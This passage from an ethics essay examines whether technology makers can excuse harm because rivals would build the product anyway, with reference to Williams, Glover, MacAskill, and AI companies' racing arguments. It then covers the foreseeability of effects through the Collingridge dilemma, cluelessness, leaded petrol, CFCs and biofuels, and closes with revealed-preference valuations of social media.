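2. So refusing would prevent no harm.
3. A product's harm gives a maker a reason to refuse only if refusing would prevent some of it.

Therefore the harm gives the maker no reason to refuse.

People who argue this way can admit that their product does harm on balance, so they needn't believe the value-neutrality thesis. They assume that the product would exist without them, which is a factual claim about *replaceability*, the degree to which somebody else would have built the same thing. They also assume that makers answer only for harm they could have prevented, a moral claim that people who agree on all the facts can still dispute. Makers who rely on the argument still have a duty to weigh harm, because without inquiring they can't know that somebody else's version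 would do as much.

### George the chemist

The best-known challenge to the moral claim comes from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly to keep that man out.

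Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness results, will tell George to accept, and Williams thinks they will find this obvious. On their view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, an idea Williams calls negative responsibility.

Williams thinks the answer is wrong for George because opposing these weapons is one of the commitments around which George has built his life, and the utilitarian expects him to drop it because another chemist's zeal changes which choice has the better outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, since it cuts George's actions off from his own convictions. The objection doesn't depend on how terrible George would feel in the job, since a utilitarian can reply that if taking the job is right, those feelings are irrational and shouldn't count for much.

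Williams doesn't conclude that replaceability never matters. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams suspects that Jim should probably do it, but thinks a utilitarian reaches that answer too easily.

A weakness of the argument from integrity is that it gives makers a reason to refuse only when the work violates their convictions. It applies to George but not to the zealous chemist, who has no objection to the job.

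### Glover on making no difference

Glover's (1975) *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* discusses a scientist much like George, as well as British arms sales to South Africa. Glover thought consequences settle such questions, so he looked for consequences that people who use the excuse overlook. He distrusted the excuse from the start, because someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or police torturer.

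Glover separates the claim that an act makes *little* difference from the claim that it makes *none*. An act often seems to make little difference only because we compare it with a very large problem. A donation that saves one life has no noticeable effect on world hunger, but saving a life is plainly worth doing.

Other mistakes come from confusing two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate with one vote fewer than the opponent loses completely, and a vote that doesn't tip the result doesn't affect who wins. A power shortage has what Glover calls a discrimination threshold, the point at which people begin to notice a difference. Someone who leaves a heater on might lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which nobody can perceive, but each heater still makes the blackout longer.

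Glover argues that harms too small to notice still count, and illustrates this with a hundred armed bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have scruples, until one of them points out that nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as before, though no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover's *principle of divisibility* avoids the absurd conclusion that no bandit did any harm. It holds that if a hundred similar acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it.

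Many harms from software are like the missing beans. If twenty engineers each make a change that deprives a million users of three minutes of sleep a night, no user would notice the effect of any one change. Together, though, the changes would make each user lose an hour a night, and each engineer would be responsible for a twentieth of that loss.

The divisibility principle doesn't help with George, whose refusal apparently wouldn't reduce the total harm. Glover thinks the common objection "What if everyone did the same?" fails too, because a fair description of George's act has to include that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. Once the description includes this, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about George.

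Glover gives more weight to side effects. A scientist who turns the job down might find useful research that other candidates wouldn't have looked for. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job while secretly working as slowly as possible means years of deceit, which people find hard to confine to one part of their lives. Williams had been sceptical of such appeals, since George is not prominent enough to set a precedent and other chemists have probably made up their minds. He may be right about George, but a well-known founder's refusal would reach more people.

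Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these *spirals*. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. A small party that loses votes looks hopeless and loses more at the next election. Refusals or excuses could spread among engineers in the same way, but nobody can predict where a spiral will begin or how quickly it will grow.

Glover gives less weight to fairness. Suppose eight men are pushing a car uphill when six would be enough. If one stops, the others have to push harder, which is unfair to them. But a voter who stays at home while the party wins anyway doesn't burden other voters, so Glover sees no unfairness in it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, objects that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody. Makers often do burden others. If several firms leave out a harmful feature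 and one adds it, the others lose customers to the firm that took advantage of their restraint.

Glover accepts the excuse when the side effects are too small to matter. He prefers this to what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks people who follow that principle can end up putting their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. He concludes that when the excuse does succeed, it may be better not to publish the fact.

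### Calculating the difference

Both philosophers take it as given that the replacement will appear. Real makers have to estimate the chance, and the difference they make to the harm is

harm with the maker − (probability of a replacement × harm the replacement would do)

Suppose a product would do 100 units of harm, and there is an 80 percent chance that if its maker refused to build it, someone else would build a version that does 90. Refusing then has a 20 percent chance of preventing all 100 units and an 80 percent chance of preventing only 10. On average, it prevents (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 10) = 28 units. The excuse implies that refusing would prevent none, while it would prevent all 100 if nobody else could build the product.

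| Case | Harm with the maker | Probability of a replacement | Harm the replacement would do | Maker's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would build it | 100 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Likely, slightly milder rival | 100 | 0.8 | 90 | 28 |
| The same rival, two years later | 100 | 0.8 | 72 | 42.4 |
| Certain, identical rival | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Certain, worse rival (George's case) | 100 | 1 | 150 | −50 |

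If the replacement would be no more harmful than the maker's product, refusing to build reduces expected harm unless the replacement is certain and equally harmful. The size of the reduction also depends on the probability of replacement, which makers are mostly guessing. If that probability is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the reduction is 55 instead of 28.

A technologist can add to the harm by launching a product sooner than a rival would have. Suppose the 100 units of harm are spread over the next ten years, at 10 a year, and the rival's version would do 9 a year. If the rival needs two more years to launch, its version would do harm for only eight of those years, for a total of 72 units. "It was coming anyway" is therefore a poor excuse for the harm done in the first two years. A delay may also give schools or regulators time to prepare.

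Founders who discount the harm because a rival would have caused it must also discount the good a rival would have done. If the product also does 150 units of good and the rival's version would do 140, the maker adds 150 − (0.8 × 140) = 38 units of good. The product is 50 units better than nothing, but after subtracting the 28 units of harm the maker adds, the maker's own contribution is only 10.

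### Taking a harmful job

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) used this reasoning to defend taking some harmful jobs. If a doctor at a charity saves ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would have saved nine, hiring her saves only one extra life a week. The same logic applies to harm. MacAskill imagines Sophie, an altruistic graduate who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her salary. Her replacement would have produced at least as much carbon dioxide and donated very little. So her choice leaves nobody worse off, and MacAskill thinks the people most threatened by climate change would all ask her to take the job if they understood this.

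This is a strong reply to the charge of *complicity*, the wrong of taking part in harm that others do, since it is hard to complain on behalf of victims who would have wanted Sophie to join in. But it depends on the victims being the same people either way. A trader who speculates on wheat may hurt different people than her replacement would have. MacAskill thinks her choice can still be the better one if she causes less harm than the replacement, or if the harm is an unintended side effect and her donations do far more good.

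MacAskill gives two historical examples. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than another owner would have, and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels worked in a job he hated at a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill grants that George may be right to refuse, but thinks Engels showed more integrity by working than he would have by refusing.

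Little of this defence applies to founders. Sophie's case depends on what she does with the money, and MacAskill is asking which career does the most good, not whether the harm stops mattering. He also rules out jobs such as hit man and concentration camp guard.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a blog post on the ethics of working on Wall Street, argues that MacAskill isn't entitled to that exclusion, because replaceability sets no moral limit and would excuse a drug dealer or someone who drops a nuclear bomb. MacAskill says that a morally sensitive person couldn't bring herself to do such jobs, but the post replies that many people who do terrible things think of themselves as good, and gives the example of Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, who built houses and schools. It adds that people's comparison of the good and the harm is biased, because lives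 saved by donations are easy to count and feel like one's own achievement, while the harm is hard to estimate and feels lighter when shared with colleagues.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that replaceability can reasonably count for a banker, whose harm is indirect and depends on circumstances, but not for a hit man, whose work is wrong in itself because it violates somebody's rights. The post's author replied with an example in which ten hit men each give the same victim a dose of poison that is too small to kill alone but kills in combination with the others. All ten are still murderers. Chappell's distinction seems right for clear cases, and MacAskill does have reasons besides consequences for excluding jobs like the hit man's. But it is unclear how the distinction applies to makers, because their products usually do harm through many people's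 small contributions.

### Why 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation of which MacAskill was president, had helped to popularise the argument. Its article *The replaceability effect* told readers that if they didn't take a banking job, someone else would, so the harm of taking it was much smaller than they might guess, though not zero. In 2015 the organisation published a partial retraction, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. It still thought that people should compare what they do with what would otherwise have happened, but it apologised for having sometimes presented the idea too simply, including in partial defence of harmful jobs.

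One reason was that even if the true impact is smaller than the apparent one, say half of it, it may still be large. Another was that it is hard to predict what would happen if someone turned down the job. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be much better than the next. The person who would have taken the job also does something else instead, which has its own effects. Finally, 80,000 Hours noted that most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid harming someone even if they would be harmed anyway. For example, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hit man is about to shoot them.

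### Employees and founders

Economics gives a rough idea of how replaceable an employee is. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, points out that some firms hire everyone who meets their standard, so that a person who stays away leaves the firm one worker short. Other firms respond to supply and demand. In the simplest model, an extra willing worker raises total employment by

*e*<sub>d</sub> ÷ (*e*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>d</sub>)

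Here *e*<sub>d</sub> measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages, and *e*<sub>s</sub> measures how strongly workers' willingness to do the job responds to them. If the two are equal, each new entrant on average adds half a worker and displaces half of another. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on Kuhn's post, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8. If that is right, the probability of a replacement also lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the employee's difference in the example above lies between 28 and 82. Another commenter thought that firms with a fixed standard would raise it as their field filled up, making their workers more replaceable than Kuhn supposes.

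A founder has no queue of applicants waiting to take their place. Someone else would build a replacement only if they had the idea, the money and the skill, and it would be similar only if they made similar design choices. This does happen, as with the rival app that was about to launch, but for generations the Chamberlens' forceps had no common substitute. It is inconsistent for a founder to tell investors that nobody else can build the product and then tell critics that someone else would.

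Even if rivals would have built a similar product, they might not have included a particular feature. If they would have launched a photo app without a public like count, the founder who adds one is responsible for all of its effect. When a founder's successful launch persuades competitors to enter the market, the founder can't cite their products as proof that the harm would have happened anyway.

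### Arms sales

Butterflies and Wheels makes two replies to Blair. The first, that consequentialists must call an act with bad consequences wrong whoever else might have done it, is mistaken, because consequentialists compare an act with its alternatives, and Blair was offering such a comparison. The second reply is stronger. If a group of young men is determined to rob an old man, the one who does it is still to blame, even if a friend would have done it instead. Blair's point might mean that a British withdrawal would do less good, but it doesn't establish that the sales are justified.

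How easily a seller can be replaced also depends on the weapon. A buyer can presumably find other rifles within weeks, but an advanced aircraft may have few other sellers, and they may charge more or deliver later. If so, refusing to sell prevents some harm even when another country eventually makes the sale. Anyone using the argument honestly would have to assess each sale separately.

### Racing less careful rivals

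Companies that build a technology they consider dangerous sometimes go further and say that staying out would make things worse. This is George's case in the calculation above, where the replacement does more harm, so the maker's difference is negative.

The artificial intelligence company Anthropic reasons this way about pausing. Until February 2026, it was committed to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it changed this because the overall risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do useful work on safety. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of others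 from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic (2026) adds in the policy's version history that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

The reasoning is coherent, but George and Schindler could do good by working slowly, whereas a company that wants influence over a fast-moving field has to keep up with it, and so may push everyone else to move faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make this objection about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what human minds can. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that racers give up some safety for speed, in reply to supporters who think each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that building AGI without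 regard for safety is faster and easier, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

The simple calculation leaves this out because it assumes everybody else's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a careful company's product would do 100 units of harm, and if the company stayed out, a careless rival would certainly fill the gap with a product that does 150. The careful company appears to prevent 50. But if its entry leads four other companies to hurry, and each does 15 more units of harm as a result, it has added 60 and made things 10 units worse. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The case for entering depends on whether the company's extra care prevents more harm than its entry causes by making others hurry.

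The companies making that judgment have a stake in it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Savior's Trap", in which a company thinks its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own and concludes that it must get there first. Several companies can believe this about one another at once, though they can't all be the safest. Butterflies and Wheels observes that in ordinary life, too, people mostly use the excuse when they have something to gain from the act.

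Glover's spirals apply here too. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI is concerned that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow.

If makers go ahead only because their rivals would, they have good reason to support a rule that binds everyone, since it would remove both their problem and their excuse. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It has also adopted some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

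## How far the effects of a technology can be foreseen

To weigh a product's harm, or compare it with the harm a rival would do, a maker needs some idea of what will happen once people have the product. Makers often guess wrong. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton listed reasons why people's actions have results they didn't expect, and some of these reasons excuse a maker much better than others.

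Merton gave several reasons why people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. The most obvious is ignorance. Sometimes nobody could have known what would happen, because small differences in circumstances lead to quite different results. Often people could have found out, but only by spending time they needed for something else. Another reason is error, such as assuming that what worked last time will work again. People may also want the intended result so badly that they don't think about what else will follow, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Some people act on a basic value and regard the consequences as beside the point. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had helped to spread trade unions, which slowed the growth of that misery.

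A founder who skips research on younger users because the launch is six weeks away can't plead ignorance, since the omission comes from what Merton called immediacy of interest, a focus on near-term results that leaves later effects unconsidered. Merton also pointed out that a prediction can change the behavior it predicts, which makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. If parents hear that an app may disturb sleep and keep phones out of bedrooms, the harm may never appear, and the warning will look mistaken even though it worked.

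### The Collingridge dilemma

A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are known it has become hard to change. People now call this the *Collingridge dilemma*, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who illustrated it with the car in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In 1908 the car was new, and people could still have changed its design and the way they used it without much trouble, but they could not have foreseen the polluted air or the lead in the petrol. By the time those effects were plain, changing the car was slow and expensive.

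Parson (2016) explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that technologies are still changing in their early stages, and that their effects appear only when people use them at scale and adjust their lives around them. By then, other technologies and many people's incomes depend on the new one, so changing it means changing much else, against the wishes of those who profit from it. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

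Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he worked on the problem of control. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, collects his more specific suggestions. When nobody knows what it would cost to fix a mistake, he favored the option with low fixed costs. He also favored systems of many small units, which leave more choices open than a few large ones do. He saw long lead times, heavy capital costs and special infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle. He thought competition could make matters worse, because firms that race to perfect one design stop looking at others.

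In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that flexibility costs money, and a maker can't decide how much of it to pay for without predicting how frequent and how serious the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring pollution from cars. Croy thinks foresight comes in degrees. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Where makers know very little, Croy thinks they should pursue several designs at once and make sure that some are easy to correct. This rule is more workable than Collingridge's. It suits software particularly well, because a company can show a new feature to one user in a hundred and withdraw it the next day.

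### Cluelessness

Philosophers raise a more radical doubt about effects that nobody will ever trace. *Cluelessness* is being unable to tell whether an act's total consequences will be better or worse than the alternative's. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany who, around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she becomes an ancestor of Hitler.

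MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) summarize Lenman's argument that many of the most important acts affect which people will exist, and that many trivial acts do too, because they help cause the important ones. Each difference in who exists leads to further differences without end, so people can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences. Lenman concludes that a morality based entirely on consequences can't guide us.

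An app with a million users must have effects that no one can foresee. It changes when people go to bed and whom they meet, and therefore which children they have. This is a problem for every plausible moral view, as Greaves points out in *Cluelessness*, since they all give consequences some weight. She rejects the idea that such effects fade over time, because a child who would not otherwise have been born goes on to do things that matter more than the small delay that led to the birth.

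The good and bad surprises from a technology do not cancel out. If each one adds or subtracts one unit at random, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of their number. After 10,000 surprises the total is on average about 80 units from zero, and after a million it is about 800.

The surprises do cancel out in the *expected* value. For any story in which launching the app accidentally leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not launching it does. Someone with no reason to favour either story should give both the same probability, so the stories add nothing to the expected difference between launching and not launching. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

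Lenman objects that the reasoning relies on a *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. The rule can contradict itself. The chance that a book of unknown colour is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much smaller if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted rule fails, but replies that medical statistics depend on some version of it, and that it is plainly safe when two stories mirror each other exactly.

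She is more worried by *complex cluelessness*, in which there are specific reasons to expect one choice to have better unforeseen effects than another, specific reasons to expect it to have worse ones, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. Evaluators count the deaths of small children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and outside funding may reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care. These effects could be larger than the ones the evaluators count, and there are reasonable arguments both that the change in population is good and that it is bad. The arguments on the two sides aren't symmetrical, so nobody can simply give each side a probability of a half.

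Most technologies present both kinds of cluelessness, and the complex kind is the one that should trouble makers. Suppose the lasting effect of the invented photo app depends on whether it mostly adds to the time friends spend together or mostly replaces it. If it adds to that time, the app does 6 million units of good, and if it replaces it, 4 million units of harm. With a probability *p* of replacement, the expected value in millions is

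6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p*

The expected value is positive only if *p* is below 0.6. A founder who has heard good arguments on both sides might be able to say only that *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the expected value could be anything from plus 2 million to minus 2 million.

Greaves considers several rules for someone in this position. On a liberal rule, an act is permitted if it is best on at least one probability in the range, so the founder may launch or not. On a restrictive rule, an act is permitted only if it is best on every probability in the range, so launching and not launching are both wrong. On the rule she tentatively finds most promising, it is indeterminate which choice is permitted, which would explain why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. A sceptic can reply that a rational person settles on one probability and acts on it. Greaves notes that choosing a job or deciding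 whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage to make these choices.

Several writers think the worry about unforeseeable effects is overdone. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which gives people reason to follow them even if they can't trace the results of any single act. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares the argument with the sceptic's doubt that we know anything about the world, and holds that it should trouble us no more than that doubt does. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that distant consequences would still matter even if nobody could track them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, however, argues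 that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than she allows.

Makers can foresee effects most easily when they compare two versions of one product. For example, removing the public count of likes from a photo app would spare 40,000 users a great deal of misery, and there is no particular reason to expect the change to cause hidden harm. It is much harder to judge whether photo apps will make the world better over all time, and perhaps nobody can.

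### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist, played a leading part in inventing two products that did enormous damage. Comparing them helps to distinguish *culpable ignorance*, in which a person had reason to look into a danger and could have learned about it but didn't, from blameless ignorance.

In 1922 Midgley and his co-workers discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors already knew that lead was an industrial poison. According to Rosner and Markowitz's history of the controversy, *A 'Gift of God'?*, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that October of "a serious menace to the public health". Early production had already poisoned several people, and Clark expected lead dust to hang over busy streets. The official whose division might have run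 tests declined, partly because they could take a year, and proposed relying on the industry's data. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the question had received serious consideration but "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would be almost free of lead. Sales began in February 1923.

General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust fumes from petrol containing tetraethyl lead. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors had helped create to sell the additive, obtained the right to approve the findings before publication. In October 1924 tetraethyl lead killed five of the 49 workers at a processing plant in New Jersey and severely poisoned another 35. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925.

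In a speech the month before, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had described the dilemma, fifty-five years ahead of Collingridge's book. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger.

The Surgeon General appointed seven experts to investigate leaded gasoline, among them David Edsall of Harvard, who had criticised the Bureau of Mines study. In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) found no good grounds for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel. They admitted that they had studied few people for a short time, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body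 led to chronic disease. They wrote that the investigation must therefore continue.

For decades, research on lead depended heavily on a few experts. Genus and Stirling report that the findings of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority in the 1930s, became the basis for a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. The companies financed scientists willing to support them, according to *Ethyl lead gas history*. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting the first American health-based limit, which the government issued in December 1973. A systematic review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, attributes lower intelligence and behavioural problems in millions of children, and the early deaths of millions of adults, to leaded petrol.

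Careful people could disagree in 1926 about banning leaded gasoline, but it is much harder to defend selling it in 1923. Lead was a known poison, and the sellers had received written warnings, yet they had not tested what the product would do to the people who breathed it.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed a responsible replacement for the refrigerator gases of the 1920s, which were poisonous or flammable. Thomas Midgley's team found in 1928 that a CFC was neither, and in 1930 he showed this to a meeting of chemists by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but this also lets them last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom can destroy many molecules of the ozone that shields living things from that light. In 1973 the scientist James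 Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, judged them harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the threat to ozone a year later, thirty years after Midgley's death.

Parson distinguishes new technologies from new ways of doing harm. A new product often does harm through pollutants that people already understand, and governments have usually brought such risks under control eventually. They have had more trouble with newly discovered mechanisms, as with CFCs. Leaded petrol fits this pattern poorly, because lead was a familiar poison and control still took half a century. The main obstacles seem to have been money and the industry's control over the research.

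The systematic review of leaded petrol describes CFCs as the same error, the adoption of an unproven technology without regard for its consequences. That seems unfair to Midgley, since no toxicity test of the 1920s would have revealed the danger to the ozone layer. The criticism is fairer to the companies that later sold far larger amounts, because someone could have asked where the gas was going. After the danger was made public in 1974, nobody could claim not to have been warned, though there was still room to doubt the warning. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production worldwide.

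### Biofuels

The harm from biofuels was harder to foresee than that from leaded petrol, but easier to foresee than that from CFCs. Soon after 2000, American and European governments began to promote fuel from crops as an answer to climate change, scarce energy and rural poverty, and environmental groups supported them. *Once the rockets are up, who should care where they come down?* (Tempels and Van den Belt, 2016) describes how this support collapsed. In 2007 the demand for crops as fuel appeared to be one cause of the rise in food prices that led to riots in several poor countries. A year later a study estimated that if the United States made another 56 billion litres of ethanol a year from maize, this would divert 12.8 million hectares of American cropland, and farmers elsewhere would cultivate 10.8 million more hectares to replace the lost food. Clearing that land would release so much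 carbon that emissions would nearly double over thirty years instead of falling.

Tempels and Van den Belt start from an idea they find in Max Weber and John Dewey, that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and must honestly try to foresee them. By that standard, it was foreseeable that a law obliging fuel suppliers to buy crops would tend to raise crop prices, and that farmers would tend to clear more land. The size of the effect was much harder to predict, and industry representatives still deny that there is a sound method for measuring it.

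The market also makes it easy for everyone to deny responsibility for the result. A fuel company in Iowa doesn't cut down a forest in Brazil, and people usually excuse harm that reaches its victims through a long chain of sales. That excuse is reasonable when a shop loses customers to a better one, but it is weaker for a policy justified only by its effect on the climate, because indirect emissions harm the climate as much as direct ones.

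In 2009, after the damaging studies, the European Union still aimed to get 10 percent of its transport fuel from renewable sources, mainly biofuels, by 2020, though it excluded crops from land recently converted from forest or wetland. In 2012 the European Commission proposed that food crops should supply no more than half of the target. By then farmers and fuel companies had a lot to lose, and supporters replied that the first generation of biofuels, whatever its faults, was a necessary step towards better ones.

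### Technology assessment

No single company is well placed to study effects that spread through world markets. *Technology assessment* is the organised study of a technology's likely social, economic, legal and ethical effects, meant to inform decisions about it. The US Congress founded an Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and its staff consulted panels of experts and interested groups. Its reports usually described several policies and the likely results of each instead of recommending one. The office had produced about 750 studies by 1995, when a new Republican majority cut off its funding. Several European parliaments have similar offices. Dutch researchers developed a version called constructive technology assessment, in which the assessors' findings are used in the design work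 while the design can still change.

In Parson's view, formal assessments of technology have rarely guided decisions in advance, and have drifted towards easier questions or become procedural requirements. Some European organisers have tried to make up for the lack of knowledge by consulting the public early. Tempels and Van den Belt doubt that this works, since even the experts don't know at that stage what will happen, and they mention citizens' dialogue meetings that no citizens attended. An assessment also depends on who pays for it and who may publish it, as the Bureau of Mines study showed.

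An assessor can check a new product against the kinds of harm that people already understand. A competent assessor in 1922 would have taken the danger of lead dust seriously, and one in 2003 could have asked where the replacement food would grow. But this check would not have revealed the threat to the ozone layer in 1930.

### What makers can do with limited foresight

A maker who can't foresee everything can at least respond to existing warnings. In 1922, General Motors needed to answer Clark's letter with an experiment, which didn't require predicting the future. Many warnings turn out to be wrong, so the duty is to test them, not necessarily to obey them. Courts use a similar idea of foreseeability to decide which harms a company is liable for.

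Makers also need to keep monitoring a technology's effects after launch, as the committee of 1926 urged. The ACM Code likewise requires members to reassess systems whose risks they can't reliably predict. Monitoring does little good if the seller alone controls the results. Collingridge worried about research fields that a few experts dominate, which Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe" problem.

Collingridge's remedy of keeping the product easy to change can sometimes settle a decision that would otherwise be guesswork. The founder who couldn't say whether the app would add to friendships or replace them faced an expected value between plus 2 million and minus 2 million. Suppose the founder first tries the app on one percent of its users, learns which it does, and continues only if the answer is good. A bad result does 40,000 units of harm, while a good one brings 60,000 units of benefit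 from the trial and then the full 6 million. The expected value of this plan is about 3.6 million if the probability of replacement is 0.4, and about 1.2 million if it is 0.8. The founder should run the trial in either case, without needing to know which probability is right.

A small trial often doesn't show what effects a large network will have, so a calculation of net harm based on one may be wrong. An app puts pressure on pupils to join when nearly all their classmates use it, but not when only a few do. Expanding in stages helps, because a company can compare the places that have the app with those that don't, but some effects may appear only when it is everywhere.

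Even then, a large network can change its features, often more cheaply than a carmaker can recall a car, because the company controls the software and can alter it for everyone at once. Meta's settlement with the American states requires changes of this kind for minors. A critic will say that the advice to keep the product changeable comes too late once people have their friends and photographs on the network, some earn their living there, and investors have valued the company on the assumption that it will keep growing. Closing the network would do real harm to users, but the main cost of changing its features may well be lost advertising income, which gives the company a reason to dislike the change but doesn't make it impractical.

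Changing software may not reverse the effects it has had elsewhere. If a youth club closes because its members stay at home with their phones, removing a feature won't reopen the club. A company can't promise to reverse everything its product does, so it has more reason to look for harm while the network is small.

Governments can remove even an entrenched product from the market. Engines, refineries and filling stations all over the world depended on leaded petrol, but governments phased it out. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021, ninety-eight years after the first sale.

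## What people would pay for social media, and what that leaves out

Founders accused of doing harm usually argue that their app must be good for its users, because nobody makes them open it, they could delete it in seconds, and they come back every day. This defence relies on what economists call *revealed preference*, the principle that people's choices are a more reliable guide to what they prefer than their opinions are.

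The principle has some merit. A user knows more about her own evenings than any critic does, and complaining about an app requires no sacrifice, unlike giving it up. Revealed preference also offers a way to put a number on a product's benefits, which is otherwise hard when the product is free.

### The price of giving up a free app

*Consumer surplus* is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, give the example of someone who would pay up to $100 for a pair of shoes and gets them for $70, a surplus of $30. A free app's whole value to its users is surplus. Gross domestic product misses nearly all of this value because it counts only what people spend.

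Asking users what they would pay for a free app works badly, because people who have never paid for something may name a low figure in protest. Researchers therefore usually measure *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up, which tends to be higher than willingness to pay.

A common procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly. A participant states the lowest payment she would accept to give up Instagram for a month, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she receives the offer and has to quit. Otherwise she keeps Instagram and gets no money. Suppose her true figure is $40. If she claims $60 and the computer draws $50, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she claims $20 and the computer draws $30, she has to quit for $10 less than she needs. Her answer affects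 whether she takes the offer but not its size, so she does best by telling the truth. The auctions in *How much is social media worth?* rely on the same idea, since somebody else's bid sets the price.

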